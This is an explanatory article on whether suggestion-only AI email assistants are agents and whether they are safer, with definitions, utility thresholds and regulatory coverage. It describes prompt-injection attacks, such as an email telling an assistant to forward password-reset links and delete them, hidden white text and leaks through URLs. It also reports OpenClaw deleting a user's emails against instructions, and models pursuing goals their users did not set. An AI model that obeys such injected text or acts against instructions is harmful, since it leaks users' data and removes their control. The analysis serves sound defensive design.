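# Suggestion-only AI assistants: whether they are agents, and whether they are safer

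## The webhook claim and the kind of assistant it describes

A suggestion-only AI assistant is a program that reads incoming information and proposes replies or actions, but leaves a person to carry them out. It relies on a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and produces a likely continuation. For example, an email assistant might read a customer's message and queue a draft reply, which is sent only if the mailbox's owner accepts it.

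The design is a cautious alternative to AI agents that act on their own, which spread quickly among hobbyists in early 2026. The best known was OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger. Goldman (2026) described it in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* as giving a chatbot the tools to send emails, buy tickets and book restaurants from the user's own computer. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that more access makes such systems both more fun and more dangerous. Suggestion-only assistants are an attempt to avoid that trade-off, or at least reduce it.

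### The exchange on Hacker News

On 28 February 2026, Gavriel Cohen argued in *Don't trust AI agents* that developers should treat every agent as potentially malicious and limit the damage it can do, instead of relying on it to behave. NanoClaw, his much smaller rival to OpenClaw, therefore runs each agent in its own container. The container is walled off from the rest of the computer, and the agent sees only the folders its owner has chosen to share. Cohen still called an agent with access to a person's data "inherently a high-risk arrangement".

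Programmers discussed the post on Hacker News. A commenter named VladVladikoff objected that an agent with access to an inbox can do a lot of damage even from inside a container. Another user, float4, replied that the agent could read mail and prepare drafts for the user to review and send, and guessed that this would give ">50% of the usefulness and 0% of the risk". A third, coffeefirst, also replied to VladVladikoff and saw no way to make such systems safe unless "all it does is receive information and queue suggestions for the user", adding, "But that's not an agent, that's a webhook."

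Coffeefirst's webhook remark was a reply to VladVladikoff, so it is not a rebuttal of float4's 0% figure. According to float4, taking away the power to send is enough for safety, while Coffeefirst says it is necessary, which leaves open whether anything else is required. Neither commenter offered evidence, and float4's percentages are a guess at how the trade-off might look.

In reply to float4, jrecyclebin pointed out that an agent could still use the "forgot password" button on many of the user's accounts, because the reset links go to an inbox the agent can read. To take over an account by itself, the assistant would have to fill in a form on a website and later open the link. It could do this if it had a web browser, since float4 had proposed limits only on the email connection. With access only to the mailbox, it could not take either step, although it would still read every reset link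 that somebody else triggered.

### A claim about a word and a claim about safety

Coffeefirst claims that a system that only queues suggestions should not be called an "agent", and that only such a system could be safe. People who accept one of these claims often accept the other with it, but either can be true while the other is false.

Even if the claim about vocabulary is right and a suggestion-only assistant is not an agent, it could still do harm. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter described an assistant with access only to a to-do list, reminders and web search. Another, sarchertech, replied that someone malicious could do a lot of damage by subtly changing a person's to-dos and reminders, perhaps even push a shaky marriage into divorce, though that example may be far-fetched.

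Now suppose that the assistant is an agent after all. It might still be safe, or safe enough. *Agentic Email* (2026), a post on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes a setup in which the program can read mail, has no internet connection and writes its proposed replies to a plain text file for a person to review. The post goes on calling the program an agent. If the setup protects its user, the name takes nothing away from the protection. (The post makes a more modest claim than float4 did: the setup lowers the risk without eliminating it, and costs a good deal of capability.)

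coffeefirst's remark may also be a complaint about usefulness. Asimov Addendum's *Dangerously Skip Permissions* quotes a similar joke by Dania Durnas about OpenClaw, that if you take away its claws, you have rebuilt "ChatGPT with extra steps". On this reading, "that's a webhook" means roughly "that's safe, but it isn't what anyone wanted". Float4 would disagree, since most people have no personal assistant and reviewing a draft is still better than writing every reply alone.

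### What a webhook does

A webhook is an automatic web request that one system sends to an address registered by another when a set event occurs. GitHub's *About webhooks* gives the sequence for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code:

1. A developer picks an event, such as someone adding new code to a project, and registers a web address.
2. The event occurs.
3. GitHub sends a request to that address, with data about the event.
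4. The server at that address does whatever its programmer wrote it to do.

GitHub's examples of webhook uses range from posting a notification in a chat room to deploying code on a live server. A webhook can therefore trigger an action with large consequences and no human review, so being "just a webhook" doesn't make a system safe.

Gmail can send webhook notifications about email. According to Google's *Push Notifications*, a developer registers an address for notifications and asks Gmail to watch the inbox, and must renew that request at least every seven days. When the mailbox changes, Google sends a notification that contains only the mailbox's email address and a number marking the latest point in its history. The notification doesn't include the new message's sender, subject or text, so the developer's program has to use the number to ask Gmail what changed.

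Taken literally, then, coffeefirst's comparison fails, because a webhook only sends notice of an event, and something else has to write the suggestion. A webhook can also trigger an agent, and Cloudflare's *Webhooks* gives developers code for passing webhook events to one. A fairer reading is that a suggestion-only assistant resembles a webhook: an event triggers it, it produces an output, and it takes no part in what follows. How close the resemblance is depends on what happens between the event and the output.

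### Tool calls and prompt injection

By itself, a language model only produces text. To let it do more, a developer gives it a list of functions it may request, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. When the model produces a request in the agreed format, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Programmers call this a tool call. The programmer Simon Willison thinks of agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which is one definition among several.

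The division of labour between the model and the software matters for safety, and it is the main strength of float4's proposal. The model only produces a request to send an email, and the software needs a function to carry it out. If the developer leaves that function out, the request has no effect, whatever the model outputs.

The assistant is vulnerable through what it reads, because the developer's instructions, the user's requests and the body of a stranger's email all reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell which to obey. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in content the model will read, a technique called prompt injection. *Agentic Email* reproduces Willison's example, a friendly message asking "Simon's assistant" to forward his password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email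 inbox* explains that an attacker can write the instructions in white letters on a white background, so the victim may not see anything odd.

Nobody has a complete defence. Engadget quotes Willison saying so, and *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), another post on Fowler's site, makes the point just as bluntly. Hacker News commenter msdz was more hopeful. He thought a design published by Google DeepMind might solve the problem if developers adopted it widely, and worried more about models misreading what their users mean when no attacker is involved.

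Coffeefirst argued that email agents are unsafe by describing an attack very like Willison's, in which an attacker emails the agent and tells it to forward all password-reset links. This argument works against agents that can send mail. If the assistant can only make suggestions and has no other way to reach the outside world, the same email could at most add a suggestion to the queue, such as "forward this message to the following address", which a person would have to accept.

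### One email, from arrival to accepted suggestion

For example, suppose a caterer uses an inbox assistant, and a client writes to ask whether Thursday's tasting can move to Friday and whether the price from March still holds.

| What happens | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|
| Gmail notifies the assistant's server of a change in the mailbox | Fixed code; this step *is* a webhook |
| The server fetches the new message and passes its text to the model | Fixed code |
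| The model marks the message as one that needs a reply | The model |
| The model requests a look at Friday's calendar and a search for the March quote | The model |
| The model writes a reply and a task, "move the tasting to Friday" | The model |
| The software adds both to the queue | Fixed code |
| The caterer reads the suggestions, then edits, accepts or rejects them | The caterer |
| The caterer sends the reply herself | The caterer |

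The model "settles" a step when the outcome depends on output that the developer did not write and cannot fully predict. An ordinary program behind a webhook could send every client the same acknowledgement or sort messages by keyword, but it would look up the March quote only if a programmer had foreseen that kind of question.

A developer can reduce the model's role, though, by removing the searches and having the software request exactly one draft for each message. The model then performs one step in a fixed sequence, which is close to what coffeefirst seems to have had in mind. With the searches, the model might open one old thread or twenty, and what it finds in one can lead it to the next. Both versions are suggestion-only, since neither sends anything, but the webhook comparison fits the version without searches far better. The searches also increase the assistant's exposure, because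 each one can pull more of the caterer's private correspondence into the same text as a stranger's email.

### Three ways to withhold the power to act

"It only makes suggestions" can describe three different arrangements, and they fail in different ways.

With read-only access, the assistant can retrieve data but not change it, so it has to write its suggestions somewhere else, such as the text file in *Agentic Email*. One Hacker News commenter suggested that the assistant could instead produce a link that opens the user's own mail program with the reply already filled in. However, read-only access to a mailbox doesn't restrict the assistant's other connections. When a commenter named Doublon proposed an assistant that could only read mail, notes and web pages and put everything else on a task list, two others warned that even a request to view a web page can leak secrets, because the page's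 address can contain them.

Draft-only access also lets the assistant prepare messages or changes, which a person must then send or apply. A commenter named fnord77 complained that most email providers offer no such permission, and that any program able to read mail can also send it. This is half right about Gmail. Google offers a permission only for viewing messages, but its permission for managing drafts also lets a program send messages, including existing drafts. A draft-only assistant for Gmail therefore depends on the software around the model to withhold the sending function. Apache Magpie's *tools/gmail/* takes this approach, creating drafts for a person to edit and send.

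Microsoft divides mail permissions differently. Its *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission lets a program create, read, update and delete messages but not send them. An assistant limited to this permission can still act, because it can delete incoming email.

An approval step is a different kind of protection, because the software can act but holds each proposed action until a person says yes. Anthropic's Claude works this way in Gmail by default, according to Engadget, but the user can let it send, reply and forward without asking. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classed the new option as a hazard in August 2026, with no reported harm. A read-only assistant has no permission to send, while an assistant with an approval step could act alone after one changed setting or one bug in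 the check, even though an approval step and a draft folder may look nearly identical to the caterer.

### Four risks to test

Whether any of these arrangements deserves float4's "0% of the risk" depends on which risk one has in mind. Four are worth keeping apart.

An agent may take an action that its user did not want and may be unable to undo. Engadget reports that OpenClaw deleted the emails of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, against instructions. This is the risk that a suggestion-only design addresses most directly, though the user may still accept a bad suggestion.

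Data theft, or exfiltration, means moving private information to someone who has no right to it. This requires a way to get the information out of the system, which is why Willison's "lethal trifecta" includes external communication alongside private data and untrusted content. Removing the assistant's ability to send messages closes one route, but the warning about web addresses shows that there can be others.

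The assistant may also mislead its user, with or without an attacker's involvement. A suggested reply can rely on a price that the model made up, and a summary can leave out the one sentence that mattered. Removing the assistant's ability to act does not reduce this risk, because the suggestions themselves mislead the user.

Finally, a system may pursue goals that its user did not set. Those goals may come from an attacker's email or from the model's own training. Cohen meant the second kind when he listed "a model trying to escape its sandbox" among the threats. In a suggestion-only assistant, such a goal could affect only what the assistant looks up, what it proposes and what it leaves out. Each suggestion might look reasonable by itself, so the caterer who checks them one at a time could approve them all and miss the pattern.

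## What definitions of "agent" say about a suggestion-only assistant

Whether coffeefirst was right to withhold the word "agent" depends on the definition one picks, but also on how the assistant arrives at its suggestions. The caterer from the earlier example could run any of three systems:

- A plain webhook: Gmail notifies her server of a new message, and a fixed script adds "check your email" to her task list. There is no language model.
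- A one-call assistant: the software passes each new message to a language model once and queues the reply that comes back.
- A searching assistant: before writing its suggestion, the model can request searches of her old mail and calendar, read the results and request more.

None of them can send a message. ("Plain webhook" here includes the script behind it.)

### The payroll program and the spell checker

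Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions of "agent" and suspected that each, like their own, grew out of the examples its author had in mind. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. The agenda can be a goal that a designer built in, so even a thermostat counts as an agent, as Franklin and Graesser accept.

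A payroll program doesn't qualify as an agent. Its input and output could be described as sensing and acting, but its output doesn't normally affect what it senses later. It also fails to act "over time", because it runs once and then, in their phrase, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. They also exclude a spell checker that works as an accessory to a word processor, but say that one that watched the user type and corrected mistakes on the fly "might well be an agent".

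The script behind the plain webhook is much like the payroll program. A new line on the task list has no effect on the next client's email, and the script does nothing between notifications.

The one-call assistant passes the test that the payroll program failed, at least as long as the caterer accepts some of its suggestions. Suppose the model drafts "Friday at three works for us", the caterer sends it, and the client writes back to ask for four o'clock instead. The assistant reads that reply in the inbox, so its output has changed its later input, which is an ordinary result of answering email.

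Another of Franklin and Graesser's conditions is harder for a suggestion-only assistant to meet. Before stating their definition, they list what humans, animals, robots and software agents have in common. One item is that no other entity has to feed an agent its input or "interpret and use its output". The software meets the input part because it fetches the email by itself. But a draft has no effect outside the queue until the caterer reads it and decides to send it. Taken strictly, the condition excludes every suggestion-only assistant.

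There are reasons not to apply too strictly the condition that an agent needs no "other entity" to interpret its output. Franklin and Graesser include it among the features they call the essence of being an agent, but leave it out of the definition itself. An agent that sends email also depends on the client who opens the message to interpret its output. The suggestion-only assistant differs because it has no way to get its output past its own user, but the condition doesn't distinguish the user from any other entity.

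The spell checkers don't show whether a suggestion-only assistant is an agent, because they differ in more than one way. The version that might be an agent keeps running while the user types and also makes the corrections itself. The inbox assistant is most like a checker that keeps running but only underlines the misspelt word and waits for a click, a case Franklin and Graesser don't discuss.

The searching assistant gets feedback even without the caterer, because the result of its search for the March quote becomes part of what the model reads next. The search changes the model's later input without changing the mailbox, whereas Franklin and Graesser assume that an agent changes its later input by changing its environment. So the searching assistant meets the condition about later input more clearly than the one-call assistant does.

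They also point out that "agent" commonly means either one who acts or one who acts for another with permission, as an estate agent does. Coffeefirst's denial sounds more natural in the second sense, since the caterer has let the assistant prepare her letters but not deal with clients on her behalf.

### From "anything that acts" to "tools in a loop"

The best-known textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is much broader. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser object that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. All three of the caterer's systems qualify, including the script that only writes "check your email".

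Franklin and Graesser quote Russell and Norvig, who call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". On that view, calling the script an agent is unhelpful rather than false, because its few lines of code already explain everything it does. The word is useful when a system is easier to predict from its goal than from its code, as the searching assistant is.

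Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a more demanding definition in 1995. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) summarises their idea of an agent as something that acts with autonomy, shows social ability, and balances reaction with initiative. The script only reacts. The one-call assistant can converse with the caterer in plain English, but it takes no initiative beyond answering what it is sent. The searching assistant has a better claim to being an agent, because it looked for the March quote without being told to.

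*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes a later definition by Wooldridge, in which an agent has a repertoire of actions with which it can modify its environment. Whether an assistant with read-only access to a mailbox has such a repertoire again depends on what counts as its environment. It has none if the environment is only the mailbox, but it does if the environment includes the suggestion queue, which the assistant modifies every time a client writes.

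Wooldridge also recorded the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's complaint that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) quotes the complaint and says he once collected 211 definitions by asking people on Twitter. He settled on the definition from the previous section, language models that run tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Having a goal means the loop eventually stops. He considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it because one model sometimes sets goals for another.

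His definition doesn't require an agent to change anything in the world, so a system that only runs searches in a loop can qualify. The searching assistant is therefore an agent and the one-call assistant isn't, although neither can send an email. Developers often call a system with steps fixed in advance a workflow and keep "agent" for one in which the model chooses the steps. That distinction classifies the caterer's two assistants the same way.

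Anthropic uses the word similarly. Willison's collection, *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"*, quotes Anthropic's Hannah Moran defining agents as "models using tools in a loop", and a later Anthropic article that adds the word "autonomously". That article describes Claude's Research feature, in which one model plans an investigation and starts others to search for information. Anthropic calls all of these models agents, though their job is to find information and report it. This is strong evidence against coffeefirst on current usage, at least among the people who build such systems.

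Not everyone follows that usage. In the same collection, OpenAI defines an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". That definition doesn't settle whether drafting a letter is the work or only preparation for it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks of an agent as something like an employee or intern, and in October 2025 he expected such agents to take about a decade. The searching assistant doesn't meet his standard, but neither did the coding tools of the time, which could change files and run programs, so his reason for refusing the word is different from coffeefirst's.

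The definition most favourable to counting the assistant as an agent comes from research on recommender systems, the software that proposes films or products. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that repeatedly observes, reasons, optionally plans, acts and updates its state. It can act by "producing user-facing outputs", invoking tools, or both. A queued suggestion is a user-facing output, so on this definition the assistant acts whenever it makes one. The one-call assistant may still not count as an agent, because it needs some memory or profile to update. If the software recorded which drafts the caterer rejected and passed that record to the model, the assistant would qualify.

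Franklin and Graesser's suspicion about examples applies here because recommender systems exist to give advice, and a definition that excluded advice would leave the field with almost no agents. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they survey still produce a ranked list instead of carrying out a task from start to finish. Their definition shows that specialists can find it useful to call advice an action, but not that a programmer worried about email should do the same.

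None of these authors ruled on an inbox assistant, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions to the caterer's three systems.

| Definition | Plain webhook | One-call assistant | Searching assistant | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | No | Yes, unless an agent's output must need no interpreter | Yes, with the same exception | Whether output affects later input |
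| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any input and output will do |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | No | Doubtful | Probably | Autonomy, communication and initiative |
| Willison; Anthropic | No | No | Yes | Whether the model uses tools in a loop |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Only with a memory that it updates | Yes | Whether it repeatedly observes, reasons, acts and updates |

Coffeefirst distinguished agents from other assistants by whether they act or only make suggestions. Only Franklin and Graesser's condition about interpreting output comes close to that distinction, and their definition leaves it out. Under Willison's definition, one assistant that only makes suggestions can be an agent while a simpler one is not, so coffeefirst is right only about the simpler one.

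### Suggesting and acting as two settings

Some of the earliest email agents could both suggest and act. In a 1994 article quoted by Elon University, Pattie Maes of MIT defined interface agents as programs that use AI techniques to give a user "active assistance". In 1993, Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory compared such software to a personal assistant who shares the user's working environment.

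The MIT agents learned from watching the user. When a new situation arose, such as an unread message, the agent found the most similar situations in its memory and chose an action based on what the user had done in them. It also calculated a confidence level for that action. The user had set two confidence thresholds in advance, "tell-me" and "do-it". If the confidence was above the do-it threshold, the agent carried out the action by itself. If it was between the two, the agent suggested the action and waited for approval. If it was below the tell-me threshold, the agent did neither.

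With a tell-me threshold of 0.4 and a do-it threshold of 0.9, an agent that was 70% confident would make a suggestion. Raising the do-it threshold above any confidence the agent could reach would make the agent a suggestion-only assistant, without changing its learning method, its memory or the way it chooses an action.

Maes let users pick the thresholds. In 1999, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* showed how to derive one. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead without asking.

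Call the probability that the user wants the action p. There are four possible outcomes, since the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a value, or utility, between 0 and 1, and weights it by its probability:

Expected value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Expected value of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

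Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, which is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Let C be the cost of acting when the user doesn't, which is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). If both are positive, acting has the higher expected value when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

or, after solving for p, when

p > C / (B + C).

Horvitz finds the same threshold on a graph, at the point where the lines for acting and doing nothing cross.

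Now suppose the caterer's assistant could send a reply confirming the new date for the tasting. The values in this table are invented, and its last row adds the option of suggesting the reply:

| | She wants the reply sent | She doesn't want it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Do nothing | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Suggest it | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If she wants the reply and the assistant does nothing, she loses a few minutes writing it herself, so B is 0.20. If she doesn't want it and the assistant sends it anyway, she has to explain herself to a client, so C is 0.80. The threshold is 0.80 / (0.20 + 0.80), or 0.80. At a probability of 0.70 that she wants the reply, sending is worth 0.76 and doing nothing 0.86, so the assistant should hold back. At 0.90, sending is worth 0.92 and doing nothing 0.82, so it should send the reply.

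Adding the option to suggest a reply creates two thresholds. The caterer has to glance at a suggested reply, so the values for suggesting are a little below the best in each column. Suggesting is better than doing nothing once p is above 0.40, and sending is better than suggesting only above about 0.93. At a probability of 0.85, for example, sending would be better than doing nothing, but suggesting would be better than both. The two thresholds work like Maes's tell-me and do-it thresholds, but here they follow from the benefits and drawbacks of each option.

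Under this rule, a suggestion-only design, which removes the "send" row, leaves the caterer worse off only when p is above 0.93. Even then the loss is small, since at complete certainty sending is worth 1.00 and suggesting 0.95. If a mistaken action did much less harm, as with adding a reminder that she can easily delete, removing the option to act would leave her worse off more often. The calculation assumes that the estimate of p is accurate, but an attacker who writes the email also writes part of the evidence behind that estimate.

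Microsoft's April 1999 patent application, with Horvitz as inventor, likewise describes automatic action and suggested action with user approval as two options of one method. Professor Mutlu gives a more recent example in his 2026 course slides, where he asks students to design rules for when a system moves between waiting, asking and acting. In his example, the system asks when it is more than 70% confident that an email contains a date or time. It acts once the user has accepted at least five similar suggestions, so a user could end the suggestion-only phase just by accepting enough of them. The system goes back to asking if the meeting conflicts with an existing event.

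Whether the suggestion-only version is an agent may depend on what the word describes. If "agent" describes how a program works, the answer should be the same for both settings, and Maes used one word for both. But it could also describe what a program can do in a particular place. Franklin and Graesser say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in an environment without light, even though its machinery is unchanged. By the same reasoning, an assistant could be an agent in a mailbox where it can send email but not in one where it can't. This is a respectable defence of coffeefirst, though it is stronger when the assistant lacks permission to send than when a high threshold stops it, because someone can lower the threshold again.

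LookOut complicates the contrast further, because its "action" was to open the calendar, fill in an appointment and leave the user to edit and save it. Horvitz counted this as automated action, but float4, the commenter who proposed drafts, would probably have called it a draft.

### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to treat agency as a yes-or-no property. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

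- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions far into the future.

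Removing the assistant's ability to send messages reduces its directness of impact to nearly zero but doesn't change the other characteristics. The searching assistant still works out how to answer a question about a March quote, and each search can depend on the one before. The plain webhook scores close to zero on underspecification because a programmer has specified everything it does.

Chan and colleagues illustrate increasing agency with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers and takes the notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would search the related work by itself. It would still produce a document for someone to read, so they evidently don't think a system needs direct impact to become more agentic. They also don't think working without an operator is enough for agency. Many factory robots work that way for long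 periods, and Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but deny that they have agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making.

Directness matters more when the subject is harm. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which uses the same four properties, distinguishes chatbots, which often cause harm through people who act on their output, from agentic systems, which can cause it directly. Its examples are a person deploying malicious code that a model wrote and a system hacking websites by itself. By this distinction, the inbox assistant belongs with the chatbots, even if it searches in a loop. However, how the harm comes about gives little indication of how severe it can be.

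Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also try to grade the size of the effect. They rate agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy, where efficacy means the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. One of their examples contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute them. They grade efficacy by combining how much control an agent has with the kind of environment it works in. In a "mediated" environment, an agent can affect the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it.

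That describes the inbox assistant well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve efficacy level 0 for systems that only observe, so an assistant with read-only access to a mailbox ranks above 0 if the caterer reads its suggestions and acts on some of them. On their scale, which runs to 5, a system with limited influence in a mediated environment gets a 2. One whose advice produces substantial and lasting changes gets a 3, the same as a system with limited powers that acts directly on physical objects.

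The scale is less helpful for the comparison coffeefirst had in mind. Its categories of environment are simulated, mediated and physical, and an agent that sends email fits none of them neatly. The agent doesn't handle physical objects, but it can contact a client without anyone's permission. If its environment counts as mediated because the client must still read the email and respond, the agent falls into the same category as an assistant that can only draft. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their levels as rough guidance that needs refinement, and a category for direct digital action would be a useful addition.

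They also mention a possible measure called empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to influence its future input through its actions. This is close to the condition the payroll program did not meet, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. For the one-call assistant, the number would depend on the caterer. If she rejected every draft, it would be near zero, and if she accepted every draft without reading it, it would be about the same as for an assistant that sends its own replies.

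*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It names five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level 1, the user is in charge throughout, and an agent that proposes an action doesn't execute it until the user approves. The inbox assistant seems to belong at this level, and the paper calls even a level 1 system an agent.

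The searching assistant is harder to assign to a level. A level 1 agent takes no action unless the user calls on it, and Feng and colleagues count fetching information from a website as an action. An assistant that searches old mail whenever a message arrives has arguably taken several actions before the caterer knows about them. It begins to resemble level 4, where the agent plans and works by itself and asks the user mainly to remove obstacles or approve consequential steps. So the level depends on what the assistant does before it asks for approval, as well as on whether it asks.

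Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may have a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps consulting its user has a lot of agency but little autonomy. In the arrangements from the previous section, removing the function that sends email lowers the assistant's agency, while adding an approval step lowers its autonomy and leaves the function in place.

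Feng and colleagues think an agent that needs only a user's simple approval to make money carries similar risks to one that can make money by itself. An approval step helps the caterer roughly in proportion to the attention she gives it.

Mitchell and colleagues grade a different property, the model's control over the program around it. The lowest level is a "simple processor", where the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. The next two levels are a router, where the model picks between paths, and a tool call, where it chooses a function and its inputs. In a multi-step agent, the model controls whether the program continues and what it does next. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code. The one-call assistant is a simple processor, or a router if the model also decides which messages need a reply. The searching assistant is a multi-step agent, one level below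 the top.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users cede control. The scale is an imperfect guide to those risks because it measures control over the program, not over the world. For example, a router might read a complaint and choose between "refund the customer" and "do nothing", with code that carries out the choice immediately. The scale ranks this router below the searching assistant, which can't pay anyone, so the order is backwards for float4's purposes.

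Grading agency by degree only partly settles whether the assistant is an agent, because "how much of an agent is it?" has no single answer either. Letting the assistant search moves it up Mitchell and colleagues' scale without making its impact more direct, and taking away its power to send doesn't change its position on that scale. Anyone assessing the assistant's risk should consider these properties separately.

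Even if agency comes in degrees, however, we can still ask where to put the cut-off for calling something an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at the bottom of the scale, saying that something without a goal, or without any influence on its environment, is not an agent. Coffeefirst in effect proposed a higher cut-off, at direct impact. That is coherent, but it groups the searching assistant with a script that writes "check your email", and most of the definitions above separate the two. Someone describing a product can avoid choosing a cut-off by listing what the product can do, but lawmakers and technical standards bodies have to decide which systems their rules cover.

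## How laws, standards and security agencies draw the line

Definitions in official texts can determine whether a company has legal duties, though some affect only which security advice it should follow. Several of these texts cover the caterer's assistant without using the word "agent", and some of the strictest rules apply to software that only gives advice.

### "AI agent" and "AI system" in the international vocabulary

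ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard from 2022, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. It separately defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

The inbox assistant is an AI system, since its drafts are content and its proposed tasks are recommendations. Whether it is also an AI agent depends on what counts as taking an action. The assistant that searches is an agent if a search counts as an action. The one-call assistant makes no searches, so it is an agent only if making a suggestion counts as an action, and the definitions don't specify whether it does.

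Neither conclusion has legal force, because organisations follow the standard voluntarily. The standard matters when another document uses its terms. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

Many official definitions count recommendations as outputs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces most official definitions to a few sources, based on a screening of 896 academic papers and a review of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The sources are chiefly a 2019 document from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and Russell and Norvig's textbook, whose definition of "agent" is broad enough to include the caterer's plain webhook.

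Sun and colleagues also propose a clearer boundary between a model and a system. The model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system adds other components, such as an input and output interface. On this view, the ability to send email belongs to the system, so two assistants built on the same model can fall under different rules. Responsibility can follow the same boundary, as in a Chinese case they describe. The court held the developers of the AlienChat application, rather than the underlying model's developer, responsible for obscene output because the application's own components had elicited it.

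### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems" and has no separate category for agents. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Both of the caterer's language-model assistants meet this definition, whether or not they can send anything.

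The plain webhook doesn't qualify as an AI system under the Act because it infers nothing. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, exclude systems that only follow rules written by people to carry out operations automatically. The Act therefore distinguishes a webhook from even the simplest suggestion-only assistant, whereas coffeefirst treated the two as the same.

The EU AI Act attaches few duties to AI systems in general. Its heavier duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, which include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness but not answering a client's question about a tasting.

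But suppose the caterer is hiring waiters, and the applications arrive in the same inbox. An assistant built to help with recruitment would be on the list. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

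- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

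An assistant that files each application under the right vacancy would probably be exempt. One that recommends whom to interview probably wouldn't be, even if the caterer writes and sends every invitation herself, because the recommendation is likely to influence whom she invites. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it can't be exempt. Profiling includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's reliability or performance at work, which ranking applicants will often involve.

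A provider that relies on the exemption must document why its system qualifies. Classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a general email assistant doesn't become a recruitment system merely because one customer receives a CV. But under Article 25, a user who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The caterer could therefore take on those duties by setting up her general assistant to rank applicants, even if it couldn't send email.

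The Act's bans on some uses of AI have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as toys, that EU safety laws already cover.

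### What security agencies mean by "agent"

Security agencies come closer to coffeefirst's distinction. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST asked companies and researchers for advice on making AI agents secure. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agent systems as capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. It covers only systems that can affect "external state", which means making persistent changes outside the agent system itself. NIST excluded general information about chatbots. It also excluded systems that retrieve documents for a model to use in its answer, unless developers had set them up to act autonomously.

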